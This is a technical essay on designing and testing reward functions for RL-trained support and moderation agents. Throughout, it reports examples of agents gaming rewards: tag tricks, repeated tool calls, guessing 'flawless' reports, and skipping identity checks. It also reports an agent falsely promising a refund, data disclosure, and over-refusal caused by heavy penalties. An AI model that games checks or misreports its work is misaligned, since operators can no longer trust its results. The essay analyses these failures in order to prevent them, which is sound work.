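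A budget limits only the actions it counts. In one published example, a customer refuses to send a photo and demands her money back, and the agent replies that it will start the refund process immediately, although it has no way to do so. The reply did not count against the voucher budget, and the conversation received full marks for logic, even though the marking instructions give no credit for promising refunds. An average also doesn't determine who gets a voucher. An agent could meet the 30% target by giving vouchers to the angriest customers and turning away polite ones with better claims.

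A fixed penalty is better when a company knows what each handover costs it, and it keeps training rewards comparable from week to week. An adjustable penalty is better when capacity is actually limited. Handovers that the rules require should not count towards that limit, or the agent will keep cases that a person should handle. The penalty also stops adjusting when training ends, so the voucher share can rise above the target if more difficult customers arrive later.

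### Harms that resolved tickets cannot offset

Suppose a customer's parcel has gone to a neighbour, and she asks the agent for the neighbour's phone number. Giving it out might solve her problem, but the neighbour would bear the harm and has no say. A company should not let an agent weigh such a disclosure against a resolved ticket. The reward function can give the disclosure a very large penalty or a score of zero, and the company can also block it outside the reward function.

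A large penalty deters violations only if the system detects them often enough. Suppose the penalty for disclosing personal data is 1,000, but the judge model notices only one disclosure in 2,000. The expected penalty is 0.5, so a disclosure that secures a resolution worth 1 still increases the agent's expected reward. A huge penalty also makes it harder for the agent to learn from differences between the other rollouts. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and −1,000, their advantages in standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, are +0.579, +0.577, +0.577 and −1.73. The correct resolution gets almost the same advantage as the two rollouts that scored 0. With a penalty of 1, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the division, a penalty of 1,000 would make the single bad rollout dominate the update, and the agent might start refusing every request that involves personal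 data.

When an agent discloses someone's data, it is better to give it the lowest reward on the scale, whatever else it achieved, than to multiply its reward by 0. Multiplying by 0 does stop good service from making up for the disclosure, but an ordinary failure also earns zero, so an agent that is about to fail anyway loses no reward by disclosing data. On a scale where a wrong resolution earns −2, a disclosure could earn −3.

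Neither method helps much with rare events. If the agent discloses data in one of 100,000 rollouts, a run with 2,048 rollouts per step will produce an example about once every 49 steps. A block doesn't depend on examples. The shop can write its lookup tool to return only the records of the customer who has proved her identity, so the agent never sees the neighbour's number.

Fixed rules can also control handovers to a human. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can prompt a proposed handover, but fixed rules determine whether it takes place. A shop could use such rules to guarantee that every claim above EUR 100 reaches a person, whatever the agent has learned.

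A company that runs an agent with access to customer data has accepted some risk in exchange for the agent's benefits. This is one objection to absolute prohibitions, but the company's decision to accept that trade doesn't mean the agent should make a similar one in each conversation. The company can keep the remaining risk small by limiting what the agent can see.

The block and the low reward work best together. If the tool rejects a forbidden lookup but the reward ignores the attempt, training won't discourage the agent from trying again, and it may succeed wherever the block has a gap. For instance, the neighbour's number might appear in a courier's note on the customer's own order. So the shop also needs to check outgoing messages for other people's details and include such notes in its training cases.

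## Partial credit, conversation length and tool calls

The reward values a company assigns to errors and handovers affect training only when rollouts of the same case earn different rewards. Under an all-or-nothing reward, which researchers call sparse, a weak agent often earns 0 in every rollout of a case. A dense reward also gives credit for progress, which creates more differences to learn from but also more ways to raise the score without finishing the job.

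### Groups without signal

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, a group of n rollouts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and only successes with probability pⁿ. Either way, the group gives no signal. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* gives defaults of eight rollouts per case and 128 cases per step, which lead to these figures:

| Success rate | Groups without signal | Useful groups out of 128 |
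|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 19 |
| 10% | 43% | 73 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 127 |
| 90% | 43% | 73 |
| 98% | 85% | 19 |

An agent therefore learns most from a sparse reward when it succeeds about half the time, and it again learns little once it has nearly mastered a case.

Running more rollouts per case can reduce the number of useful cases when the total number of rollouts is fixed. With 32 rollouts per case and a 2% success rate, the share of groups without signal falls to 52%, but the same 1,024 rollouts cover only 32 cases. About 15 of those are useful, compared with 19 before. AWS recommends keeping the group size moderate when the reward is sparse and adding cases or training steps instead. A team can also start with easier cases, which doesn't require changing the reward.

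### Five fields out of six

AWS's July 2026 guide to multi-turn training shows how to make a sparse reward dense. In its example, an agent works through an aircraft-inspection procedure and reports six fields, such as the result of the mechanical inspection and whether the aircraft is ready. The benchmark gives 1 only if all six fields are right. The training reward in the guide is

R = (correct fields / 6) + 0.1 × (E − 1)

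E is 1 if the program can read an answer and 0 if it can't. Five correct fields earn 5/6, or 0.83. The format term adds nothing to a readable answer and subtracts 0.1 when there is none, so the agent can't collect points for neat formatting. (This works only if the reward and the evaluation accept the same format, which they did not in one of AWS's runs.)

AWS advises using the same scoring rule for training and evaluation unless there is a concrete reason not to. It gives two such reasons for partial credit. Some groups would otherwise provide no training signal, and the model learns faster with partial credit because a score of 0 doesn't distinguish five correct fields from none. In AWS's own training run, accuracy per field rose by about 16% and complete success by 13%.

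An agent can earn a lot of partial credit by guessing. Suppose 70 of 100 aircraft pass every inspection, and each of the other 30 differs from a flawless aircraft in two of the report's six fields. An agent that always reports a flawless aircraft gets all six fields right for the 70 and four right for each of the other 30. A second agent that carries out the inspections gets all six right for 75 aircraft and three right for each of the other 25.

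| Reward | Always reports a flawless aircraft | Carries out the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Per field | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| All or nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 × per field + 0.7 × all or nothing | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The per-field reward favours the agent that calls no tools and declares all 30 faulty aircraft ready. A moderation form with fields for the type, target and severity of a violation would have the same weakness, since the most common entry in each field would be "none".

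Giving complete success most of the weight corrects the order in this example. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the small weight on partial credit in any group where no rollout gets all six fields right. Balancing the cases is more dependable. If half the training aircraft are faulty, the guess averages 0.83 per field, and the inspections score higher than the guess under all three rewards.

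### Paying for tool calls

AWS warns that rewarding each tool call, which a developer might do to encourage an agent to look things up, teaches the agent to call as many tools as it can. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Vissa, Mane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated versions of Atlassian's ticket tracker, Jira, and its wiki, Confluence. In one scenario, the agent had to move a ticket to its final state, and the reward was 0.25 per call up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for extra calls. A model with 4 billion parameters scored the full 1.00 before any training. In one rollout, the agent made nine calls to the tool that changes the ticket's status and still earned the maximum, behavior that could issue nine refunds if the agent were using a refund tool.

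Rewarding tool calls for what they contribute is safer than rewarding every call. T-Tech's retrieval bonus rewarded contribution by depending on both the precision of the answer and the document sections the agent opened. Meta's length score for moderation has the same flaw as a per-call reward, because it measures the amount of reasoning rather than its usefulness.

The study's other four scenarios used more careful rewards. The most complex asked for a Jira sub-task and a Confluence page in one request. Its reward had these parts:

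| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Each correct argument, such as the title or the parent page (nine in all) | +0.10 |
| Reading the record before the change, making the change, checking it afterwards | up to +0.15 per product |
| Completing both products | +0.15 |
| A missing or invalid creation | −0.25 each |
| A duplicate creation or an invented tool name | −0.15 each |
| Each call beyond six | −0.05 |

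An agent gets the bonuses for checking only if it also produces a valid change, so it can't collect points just by reading records. The total can reach 1.35, though, and the program caps it at 1. An otherwise perfect rollout that creates the sub-task twice loses 0.15 for the duplicate and 0.05 for the seventh call, which leaves 1.15, so it still earns the full reward. To make the duplicate lower the reward, the program would have to cap the positive part at 1 before subtracting penalties.

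Vissa and colleagues compared the untrained 4-billion-parameter model with the same model after GRPO training, using the training rewards to score both.

| Scenario | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Labelling a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Creating a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Sub-task and page together | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Before training, the model often left out required fields, put values under the wrong key or stopped after reading a record. In the combined scenario, perfect rollouts rose from eight of 12 to all 12. This shows that the model could fit the reward, but not that it would handle new requests, because each scenario had only six to 12 prompts and there was no held-out test. Vissa and colleagues also had to tune every reward by hand, after pilot runs in which the model failed to improve, hacked the reward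 or stalled on a partial solution. They suggest generating the argument checks from the software's published description of its tools, so that only the bonuses for checking would need to be set by hand.

### What a turn penalty buys

Long conversations cost money and annoy customers, so developers often subtract a little from the reward for each turn. Suppose a successful resolution adds 1 and each turn subtracts 0.05. An agent that checks the customer's identity takes eight turns and succeeds in 80% of cases, for an average reward of 0.40. An agent that skips the two-turn check takes six turns and succeeds in 72% of cases, for an average of 0.42, so this reward function favors skipping the check.

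| | Success | Turn penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the identity check | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Without it | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Skipping the check avoids 0.10 in turn penalties and lowers the expected reward for success by only 0.08. In general, an agent gains by dropping k turns whenever its success rate falls by less than k times the per-turn penalty. If every simulated customer is who she claims to be, skipping the check may not reduce success at all, and even a tiny penalty will teach the agent to skip it. The training cases therefore have to include impostors.

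The same division gives the penalty more influence as the agent improves, because in more groups every rollout succeeds and only length separates their rewards. If all four rollouts in a group succeed, two in six turns and two in eight, their rewards differ by only 0.10, but the division turns that difference into advantages of +1 for the shorter two and −1 for the longer two.

*Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* describes a run in which a reward for short conversations stopped the model from learning. Amazon's engineers trained Nova Lite 2.0 on 500 programming tasks. Each began with a vague request, and a simulated user revealed more details only when the model asked. The original reward included a bonus for asking, given only if the final code passed its tests, and a bonus for finishing in fewer turns. The code almost never passed, so the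 model almost never received the bonus for asking. It learned to guess in its first turn. Every rollout then looked alike, so all the advantages fell to zero.

The revised reward was a weighted sum:

R = correctness + 0.6 × asked − 0.4 × guessed − 0.1 × repeated

Correctness is the share of tests passed. "Asked" is 1 if the model asks a clarifying question in its first turn and later submits code, and 0.6 if it asks later. "Guessed" is 1 if the first turn is code, and "repeated" is 1 if the last two turns are nearly identical. The share of clarifying questions rose from roughly 34% to 96%, but correctness barely changed because a fault in the scorer gave every rollout the same value.

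Even with a working scorer, this reward gives a lot of weight to asking questions. Perfect code without a question earns 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, and a pointless question followed by entirely wrong code earns the same. A support agent trained this way might ask every customer for an order number it already has. To avoid this, the reward could give credit for a question only when the reply contains a fact that the agent needed and could not look up.

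Amazon's advice to give a separate reward for asking seems to conflict with making bonuses depend on success, which protects against reward hacking. The better choice depends on how often the agent meets the condition for the bonus. The Atlassian bonuses required a valid change, which the model could often make before training. Amazon's condition was almost impossible to meet, so the agent learned nothing from the bonus.

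### A turn limit instead of a price

A limit on turns controls conversation length without penalizing each question. AWS suggests a limit of one and a half times the number of turns a person needs, rounded up, so a refund that takes a person six turns would have a limit of nine.

A fixed, generous limit also has a drawback. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 24 turns on a test of tool use and then shortened the limit. They also tried BudgetMix, which draws a different limit for each group of rollouts, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. The agent can see how many turns remain, and a rollout that runs out of turns earns 0. The table gives the share of tasks that a small model solved at least once in eight attempts.

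| Training | 6 turns allowed | 24 turns allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with a fixed limit | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 8.5% | 30.8% |

BudgetMix scored an average of 7.5 points higher than a fixed turn limit when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and about one point higher when it had them all. The tests covered four kinds of task, two model sizes and three training methods, but none of the tasks was customer support. A shop that tried the method would need to keep the lowest limit above the number of turns its rules require, or the agent would again learn to skip the identity check.

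The same experiments suggest that the fixed limit did poorly because the trained model had learned to recover from errors more than to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by trained and untrained models in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a simple grid game. Just after a mistake, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. Recovering from errors is useful when the agent searches for a document, but less so when the mistake is a refund that the shop can't take back.

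### Crediting single turns

If the agent asks for the photo, saves it and then refunds EUR 600 by mistake, basic GRPO makes all three steps less probable. Turn-level credit is meant to score each step separately.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, tested this on an agent that searched Wikipedia in its first turn and answered a question in its second. They calculated separate advantages for the search and the answer by comparing each with its counterparts in the group, then combined them:

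advantage of the search turn = A_search + α × A_answer

The answer turn received only A_answer. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit the search gets for the final answer.

| Reward | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% |
| Search and answer scores added into one number | 33.5% |
| Search and answer credited separately | 50.1% |

The 0% comes from an agent that had stopped using the search tool, so the fairer comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same kinds of score and differ mainly in where the credit is assigned.

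This version of GRPO becomes impractical for long conversations because it needs a fresh set of rollouts from each intermediate turn. With eight rollouts per set and five turns, a single case needs 8⁴, or 4,096, rollouts. Wei and colleagues therefore also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model predicts the remaining reward at each point, and had a judge model score the turns. On seven sets of questions, PPO with turn-level rewards averaged 44.7% correct answers, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only a final reward. The gain in accuracy is small, but the answers followed the required format in 99.9% of cases, up from 89.5%, and training was more stable.

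Wei and colleagues got much worse results when they split the conversation completely, treating each turn as a separate training example with its own reward. Accuracy fell to 29.3%, and the agent often scored well on the intermediate turns but then got the answer wrong. In the refund case, such an agent would ask excellent questions but never record the refund.

Turn-level rewards can also do worse than a sparse reward in support work. Modecrua and colleagues report that sensible-looking rewards for single turns sometimes damaged performance severely, because the rewarded steps didn't distinguish good conversations from bad ones. For example, if 95% of successful rollouts and 95% of failed ones include an order lookup, the lookup is almost useless for predicting success, but rewarding it still pushes the model towards whichever rollouts happened to include it. Designers can avoid this by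 running the agent first and measuring which steps distinguish success from failure before setting their rewards.

Accurate scores for single turns are hard to get outside simple games. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move in their grid game, and rewards based on those values kept the agent reliable under tight turn limits. On the tool-use test, where exact values can't be calculated, two methods that assign credit more finely did about as well as GRPO.

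Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, avoid inventing scores for turns by using the final check itself. A program that checks a flight booking already tests several facts, such as whether the booking exists, whether it is within budget and whether the route is right. *VICT* splits the check into these parts and confirms that together they reproduce the original score. It then searches the log for the action that produced or revealed each fact, and adjusts that action's advantage:

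final advantage = rollout's advantage + λ × (adjustment, kept between −c and c)

The constants λ and c limit the size of the adjustment. If the log doesn't clearly link an action to a part of the check, the action keeps the rollout's shared advantage. In the EUR 600 rollout, the failed part is the amount, so the adjustment would apply to the refund call but not to the request for a photo.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, *VICT* raised the success rate from 72.8% with GRPO to 91.0% on ALFWorld, a test of text-based household tasks, and from 56.8% to 81.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best competing methods reached 87.0% on ALFWorld and 74.7% on WebShop. Li and colleagues describe their results on τ-bench, the closest of their tests to customer support, as only suggestive. The method suits a team that already checks its records in separate parts, but not one whose only check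 is an overall score from a judge model.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers call extra rewards for progress shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't change which behaviour is best. The developer gives every state of the task a number, Φ, called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. Each step then earns the extra reward

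F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 1, the potentials for the refund case might look like this:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Saves the photo | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Records the refund | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Ends the conversation | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

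The extra rewards add up to zero. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain:

total extra reward = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. If the last state always has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(first state), which is the same for an honest refund, a false refusal and a conversation of 50 turns. Saving the photo, deleting it and saving it again gives +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, which adds up to the same 0.3 as saving it once. A flat bonus of 0.3 for each saved photo would give 0.6. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form is safe for every task.

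The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping useless in basic GRPO, which compares the total rewards of rollouts. Shaping adds the same amount to the total of every rollout of a case, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. A group whose rollouts all earned equal rewards therefore still provides no training signal. Shaping can have an effect only if the training method credits individual turns.

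Developers can easily break the guarantee in their implementation. If the program doesn't reset the potential to zero when a conversation ends, including when it reaches its turn limit, an agent that saves the photo and then falsely refuses the refund keeps 0.5, which is ordinary partial credit with the usual risks. The terms also don't cancel if the program scales each turn's rewards separately, or if a judge model estimates the potential and scores the same state 0.6 at the end of one turn but 0.4 at the start of the next.

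The theorem also concerns only the best possible behaviour, which a training run may never reach. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, this shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. Shaping can therefore give training a head start, but a badly chosen potential makes the starting estimates misleading.

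### When to add a term

A team should start with the check for complete success and count the groups of attempts that give no training signal. If the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, only about 6% of groups of eight give no signal, and partial credit would add risk for little gain. If it succeeds in 2%, the team should try easier cases first, and then give partial credit for passing parts of the final check, such as having a photo on file or the right refund amount. Credit for those parts is harder to earn without doing some of the work than a reward for tool calls, words or questions.

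The size of a new term should depend on how much success the company would give up for it. If a term can change the reward by w, the agent can increase its total reward even when its success rate falls by up to w. A shop that would accept losing one resolution in 100 to save two turns should set a penalty of 0.005 per turn rather than 0.05, and train without dividing by the standard deviation so that the penalty stays the same size. Before training, the team should also find the easiest way to earn the term, as with the flawless aircraft report, and compare its score with that of honest work. Once most groups contain both successes and failures, the team can remove the partial credit and train on complete success alone.

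## Testing the reward before, during and after training

A reward function is a program that can score any conversation, including one that people write by hand, so a team can find many of the function's faults before training starts.

### Conversations with known scores

Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates desktop software, requires the checking program for every training task to give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to a known correct completion. If the untouched state scores above 0, the agent can earn reward by doing nothing. If the correct completion scores below 1, the program is marking good work as wrong, as in the airline task whose answer key had a wrong total.

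A faulty check can still meet both conditions, because the correct completion and the check may be based on the same misunderstanding. Tencent therefore adds two harder tests, in which the check must reject a plausible but wrong completion and accept a different but legitimate one. Developers also split each pass-or-fail result into its separate requirements and repeat all the tests after every repair.

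For the refund case, the set might look like this:

| Conversation written by hand | Correct score | What any other score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes and the agent does nothing | 0 | Silence earns reward |
| The agent saves the photo, refunds EUR 60 and tells the customer | 1 | The check rejects good work |
| The same, but the refund is on another of her orders | 0 | The check looks only at the amount |
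| The refund tool fails; the agent admits it and hands over the details | 1 | The check accepts only one solution |
| She claims 40 days after delivery and the agent does nothing | 0 | The check on refusals looks only at the records |

The last row needs the whole reward, because the untouched records are already correct when the agent should refuse.

Handwritten conversations are tidier than real ones, so AWS also recommends scoring real outputs before training. The team runs the untrained model and a much stronger one through the independent evaluation to see how much the model needs to improve and what good work looks like. If the untrained model never succeeds, AWS advises simplifying the task before continuing.

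### Agents that ignore the case

The next test scores agents that give every case the same response. The invented support set below has 50 customers who are due a refund, 30 whom the agent should refuse and 20 whose claims require a human. The moderation set has 100 reported posts, ten of them scams. The reward values come from the section on pricing errors. In support, a correct outcome scores 1, an avoidable handover 0.3 and a wrong outcome −2. In moderation, a review scores −1, a false removal −5 and a missed violation −10.

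| Agent | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Support: does nothing | 100 × (−2) | −2.00 |
| Support: always refuses | 30 × 1 + 70 × (−2) | −1.10 |
| Support: always hands over | 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.3 | +0.44 |
| Moderation: always leaves up | 10 × (−10) | −1.00 |
| Moderation: always removes | 90 × (−5) | −4.50 |
| Moderation: always asks for a review | 100 × (−1) | −1.00 |

If the agent that does nothing scored −1.10 here, the team would know that the reward accepts silence as a refusal, the same fault that let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The team can also use the results to predict what training will favor. A support agent that gets 76 cases right and 24 wrong averages 0.76 − 0.48 = 0.28, which is less than it would score by handing over every case. The shop may want that preference, given these reward values, but it should know about it before paying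 for the training.

The scores depend on the mix of cases, so the team has to calculate them for the set it will use. If 50 of the 100 posts were scams, for example, always leaving posts up would average −5.00 and always removing them would average −2.50.

People who did not write the reward but have its code should then try to earn it without doing the task. A tester might write "we cannot refund the EUR 60" to pass a check that only searches for the amount, split a EUR 150 refund into two payments, or pad a false answer with true facts about the shop. In moderation, a tester might mention the account's age in every statement of reasons, whatever the decision. Each trick that works should be added to the permanent tests. Some hacks will still appear only during training, because a few people will try perhaps a hundred ideas, while T-Tech's training produced 2,048 rollouts per step.

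### The wrong tag in AWS's aircraft task

AWS's aircraft-inspection task comes from SOP-Bench, an Amazon test of how well agents follow standard operating procedures in 12 business areas. The benchmark only reads answers inside a tag named "final_output". In one of AWS's runs, the reward program also accepted answers in a tag named "final_response". The model learned to leave out the "final_output" tag, so its reward rose while its measured success fell.

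The reward and the benchmark score can differ widely. If a model gets 55% of cases right but uses the official tag in only a fifth of those, the reward is 0.55 and the benchmark score is 0.11. The answers are no worse, but software that reads only the official tag would miss most of them.

A faulty example in the instructions had a similar effect. AWS first trained on all the SOP-Bench tasks together, and the reward fluctuated as the tasks competed. When the engineers limited training to aircraft inspection, the reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5.0 and the validation reward (the same reward on cases outside the training set) fell. The trained model did worse on the benchmark than the untrained one. The engineers read the rollouts and found that the procedure's worked example omitted a field that the answer key required and used a different tag from the one used in the evaluation, so the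 model could not give a complete answer by following its instructions.

AWS corrected the example and dropped the field that the model could not answer. The gains mentioned earlier, 13% in task success and about 16% in accuracy per field, came after these repairs. They are the vendor's own figures, for one model on one task. AWS does not say whether 13% means percentage points, so a rise from 40% could end at 45% or 53%. Dropping a field also makes the task easier, so the comparison is fair only if AWS rescored the untrained model afterwards, which it does not mention.

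AWS's managed evaluation would not have caught the first fault, because it scores held-out cases with the same reward function used to train the agent. As AWS points out, this tests whether the agent can handle new cases, but a lenient reward is still lenient on those cases. The independent evaluation has to use a separate scorer, which here is the benchmark's exact match.

### Calibrating a judge model

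When the scorer is a judge model, the team has to compare its verdicts with people's. T-Tech did this for a judge that flags unsupported or rule-breaking answers. Stoianov and colleagues used 660 labelled answers to improve the judge's instructions and the data it received. They then stopped changing the judge and tested it on 1,025 other answers. At least three support-quality assessors had reviewed each answer, and the main comparison counted an answer as wrong if any of them had found an error.

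Against these labels, 83% of the judge's flags were right (its precision) and it caught 74% of the faulty answers (its recall), which implies roughly the following counts:

| | People found an error | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the answer | 523 | 107 |
| Judge passed the answer | 184 | 211 |

The judge and the people agreed on 734 of the 1,025 answers, or 71.6%. But two careless reviewers who both flag most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

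κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flagged 61.5% of the answers and people flagged 69.0%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would flag 42.4% of the answers (0.615 × 0.690) and both would pass 11.9% (0.385 × 0.310), so they would agree about 54.4% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 71.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.716 − 0.544) / 0.456, or about 0.38 (the published value is 0.378). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.378 looks poor for a judge that decides which agent to release.

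T-Tech then read all 291 answers on which the judge and the people disagreed.

| Reason for the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge caught missing information that people had overlooked | 40 |
| People marked a currency symbol that the annotation page had garbled | 70 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that was harmless | 67 |
| The judge missed a substantive error | 103 |
| Other | 11 |

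For the 110 answers in the first two groups, either the human label was wrong or the assessors had applied different criteria. Correcting those labels raises kappa to 0.619, precision to 0.89 and recall to 0.83.

The corrected agreement figure is probably somewhat too high, because T-Tech relabelled only answers on which people and the judge had disagreed, so each change could only increase agreement. Some of the original agreement was also accidental. T-Tech checked 124 answers that both had flagged and where the judge had reported only broken response rules. In 69 of them, people had marked a garbled currency symbol, while the judge had found a real violation. A team repeating this exercise should also have someone reread a random sample of agreed cases, including some that both sides passed, without seeing the judge's verdict.

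The 103 missed errors matter most if the judge supplies the reward, since training can make unpenalized errors more common. Grouping them by type would show where the reward needs a specific check. The 67 harmless additions require the company to decide whether an agent may add a friendly remark that its sources don't support.

A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not hold for another. In the test, the judge flagged 107 of the 318 answers that people had passed, a false-alarm rate of 34%, or 19% after the corrections. But in the offline evaluation it flagged only 8.6% of all the final agent's answers, so its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower. A team should label a new sample of answers whenever training has noticeably changed them.

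Better instructions can improve a judge considerably. T-Tech's second judge checks whether a response meets the customer's need. To improve it, another language model read samples of its mistakes and proposed new instructions, which T-Tech kept only if they improved the results on 276 development answers. People then made the final edits. On 270 answers from other versions of the agent, the judge caught 75% of the failures that most assessors had marked, up from 42% with the original instructions. Precision rose from 0.61 to 0.65 and kappa from 0.37 to 0.60.

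### How simulated customers differ from real ones

An agent can also do well because its simulated customers are unusually easy to serve. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers with the same agent.

The models simulating customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest in communication style, where that model scored 45.1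 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. This is another reason not to use simulated satisfaction as a reward. The human participants were paid to follow a script and had no money at stake, so real customers may differ from the models even more.

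Simulated customers don't always bias results in the same direction, so a company can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *UserRL* (2025) reports that models tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones in two of its training environments, though the real users were five computer-science students who sometimes gave hints.

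These differences can affect what the agent learns. If every simulated customer attaches a photo of the damage without being asked, an agent that never asks for one gets the same reward as an agent that would ask if it were missing. A shop can fix this by controlling what the simulated customer reveals. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) takes this approach after finding that training with a larger simulator was not clearly better. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, this pattern was gone. The test had only 34 tasks and one training run per simulator, so all the score differences could be noise.

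*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that gives simulated customers varied habits, starting from brevity, scepticism, frustration and vagueness, while keeping each customer's goal the same. The researchers scored versions of the program on how human the conversations looked and, to avoid producing only one convincing type of customer, on how well they covered the range of real behaviour. Human judges mistook 80.4% of the resulting customers for people, nearly twice the share for the standard simulators. Fine-tuning an agent on these conversations reportedly raised its task success with live users by 23%. This is the most direct evidence that realistic simulation helps agents serve people, though it comes from the method's developers.

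A simulator that plays difficult customers shouldn't be difficult all the time. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulator itself on 13 categories of realistic behaviour, which made it behave more like people than an otherwise identical version without that training. Its simulators still scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation in neutral scenarios.

Before release, a shop should have people play the customer in at least 100 test cases. If the agent solves 80% of cases with simulated customers but only 68 of the 100 with people, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate with people is about 59% to 77%. That range excludes 80%, so the gap is probably real.

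### Symptoms during training

The table combines AWS's advice with the failures described earlier.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero from the first step | The program cannot read the answers, or the task is too hard | Score 20 outputs by hand |
| Most groups have equal rewards | The cases are too hard or too easy, or the scorer is broken | Success rate per case; variation in each part of the reward |
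| Training reward rises, validation reward does not | The agent is memorising the training cases, or the two sets differ | Compare rollouts from both sets |
| Both rewards rise, the independent evaluation does not | Reward hacking or a lenient scorer | Read high-reward rollouts that fail the evaluation |
| Reward rises while answers shrink or handovers multiply | A cheap behaviour earns too much | Plot length and the share of each outcome |
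| More than 5% of rollouts reach the length limit | The limit is too low, or the agent is repeating itself | Read the cut-off rollouts |
| Reward stalls below its maximum | Part of the answer is impossible, or the trainable part of the model is too small | Look for the same missing part in the best rollouts |
| Reward collapses after 40 to 80 steps | The update uses rollouts from outdated versions of the model | Train only on the current version's rollouts |

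AWS interprets the third symptom as reward hacking, but this seems mistaken if the validation reward uses the same function. A model that has learned to use the wrong tag will also use it on validation cases, so both rewards will rise, and only the independent evaluation will show that the model is hacking the reward rather than improving.

When a reward stalls, checking the rollouts should probably come before AWS's first suggestion, which is to double the number of weights that training can change. In AWS's own aircraft run, the reward stalled when the instructions contradicted the answer key, and more trainable weights would not have supplied the missing field.

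When most groups have equal rewards, AWS suggests halving the group size from eight to four and training on more cases. At a 2% success rate, the smaller group size raises the share of groups that provide no signal from 85% to 92%. With twice as many cases, about 20 groups per step provide a signal, compared with 19 before, so the change mainly makes the training cases more varied.

Teams should also track whether the agent finishes separately from whether its answers are correct. An agent that runs out of turns may need a higher limit, whereas one that finishes promptly with wrong answers may need a different reward. Plotting each part of the reward separately can reveal problems that the total hides. In Amazon's programming run, the total rose because the model asked more questions, while a broken scorer gave every rollout the same value for correctness. AWS recommends changing one thing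 at a time and watching for 25 to 50 steps, and says that most failures in its runs became visible within about 30.

Each time a team uses a test set to compare versions, the set becomes a slightly less reliable measure of the version it chooses. If a team picks the best of ten equally good agents on 500 cases, and each truly succeeds 80% of the time, the winner will appear about 2.7 points better than it is, assuming independent errors. The team should therefore keep a second test set unused until it has chosen a version. T-Tech did this with conversations from two weeks later, excluding customers who appeared in the training data or the first test.

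### Trials with real customers

A randomised trial tests whether the agent helps the customers who write in, which no offline score can do. T-Tech's agent trained to sound like an operator won the offline comparison on style but closed fewer live conversations. T-Tech assigned each customer, rather than each conversation, to one of the competing systems, so that a returning customer meets the same system and her second contact counts against the agent that failed to help her.

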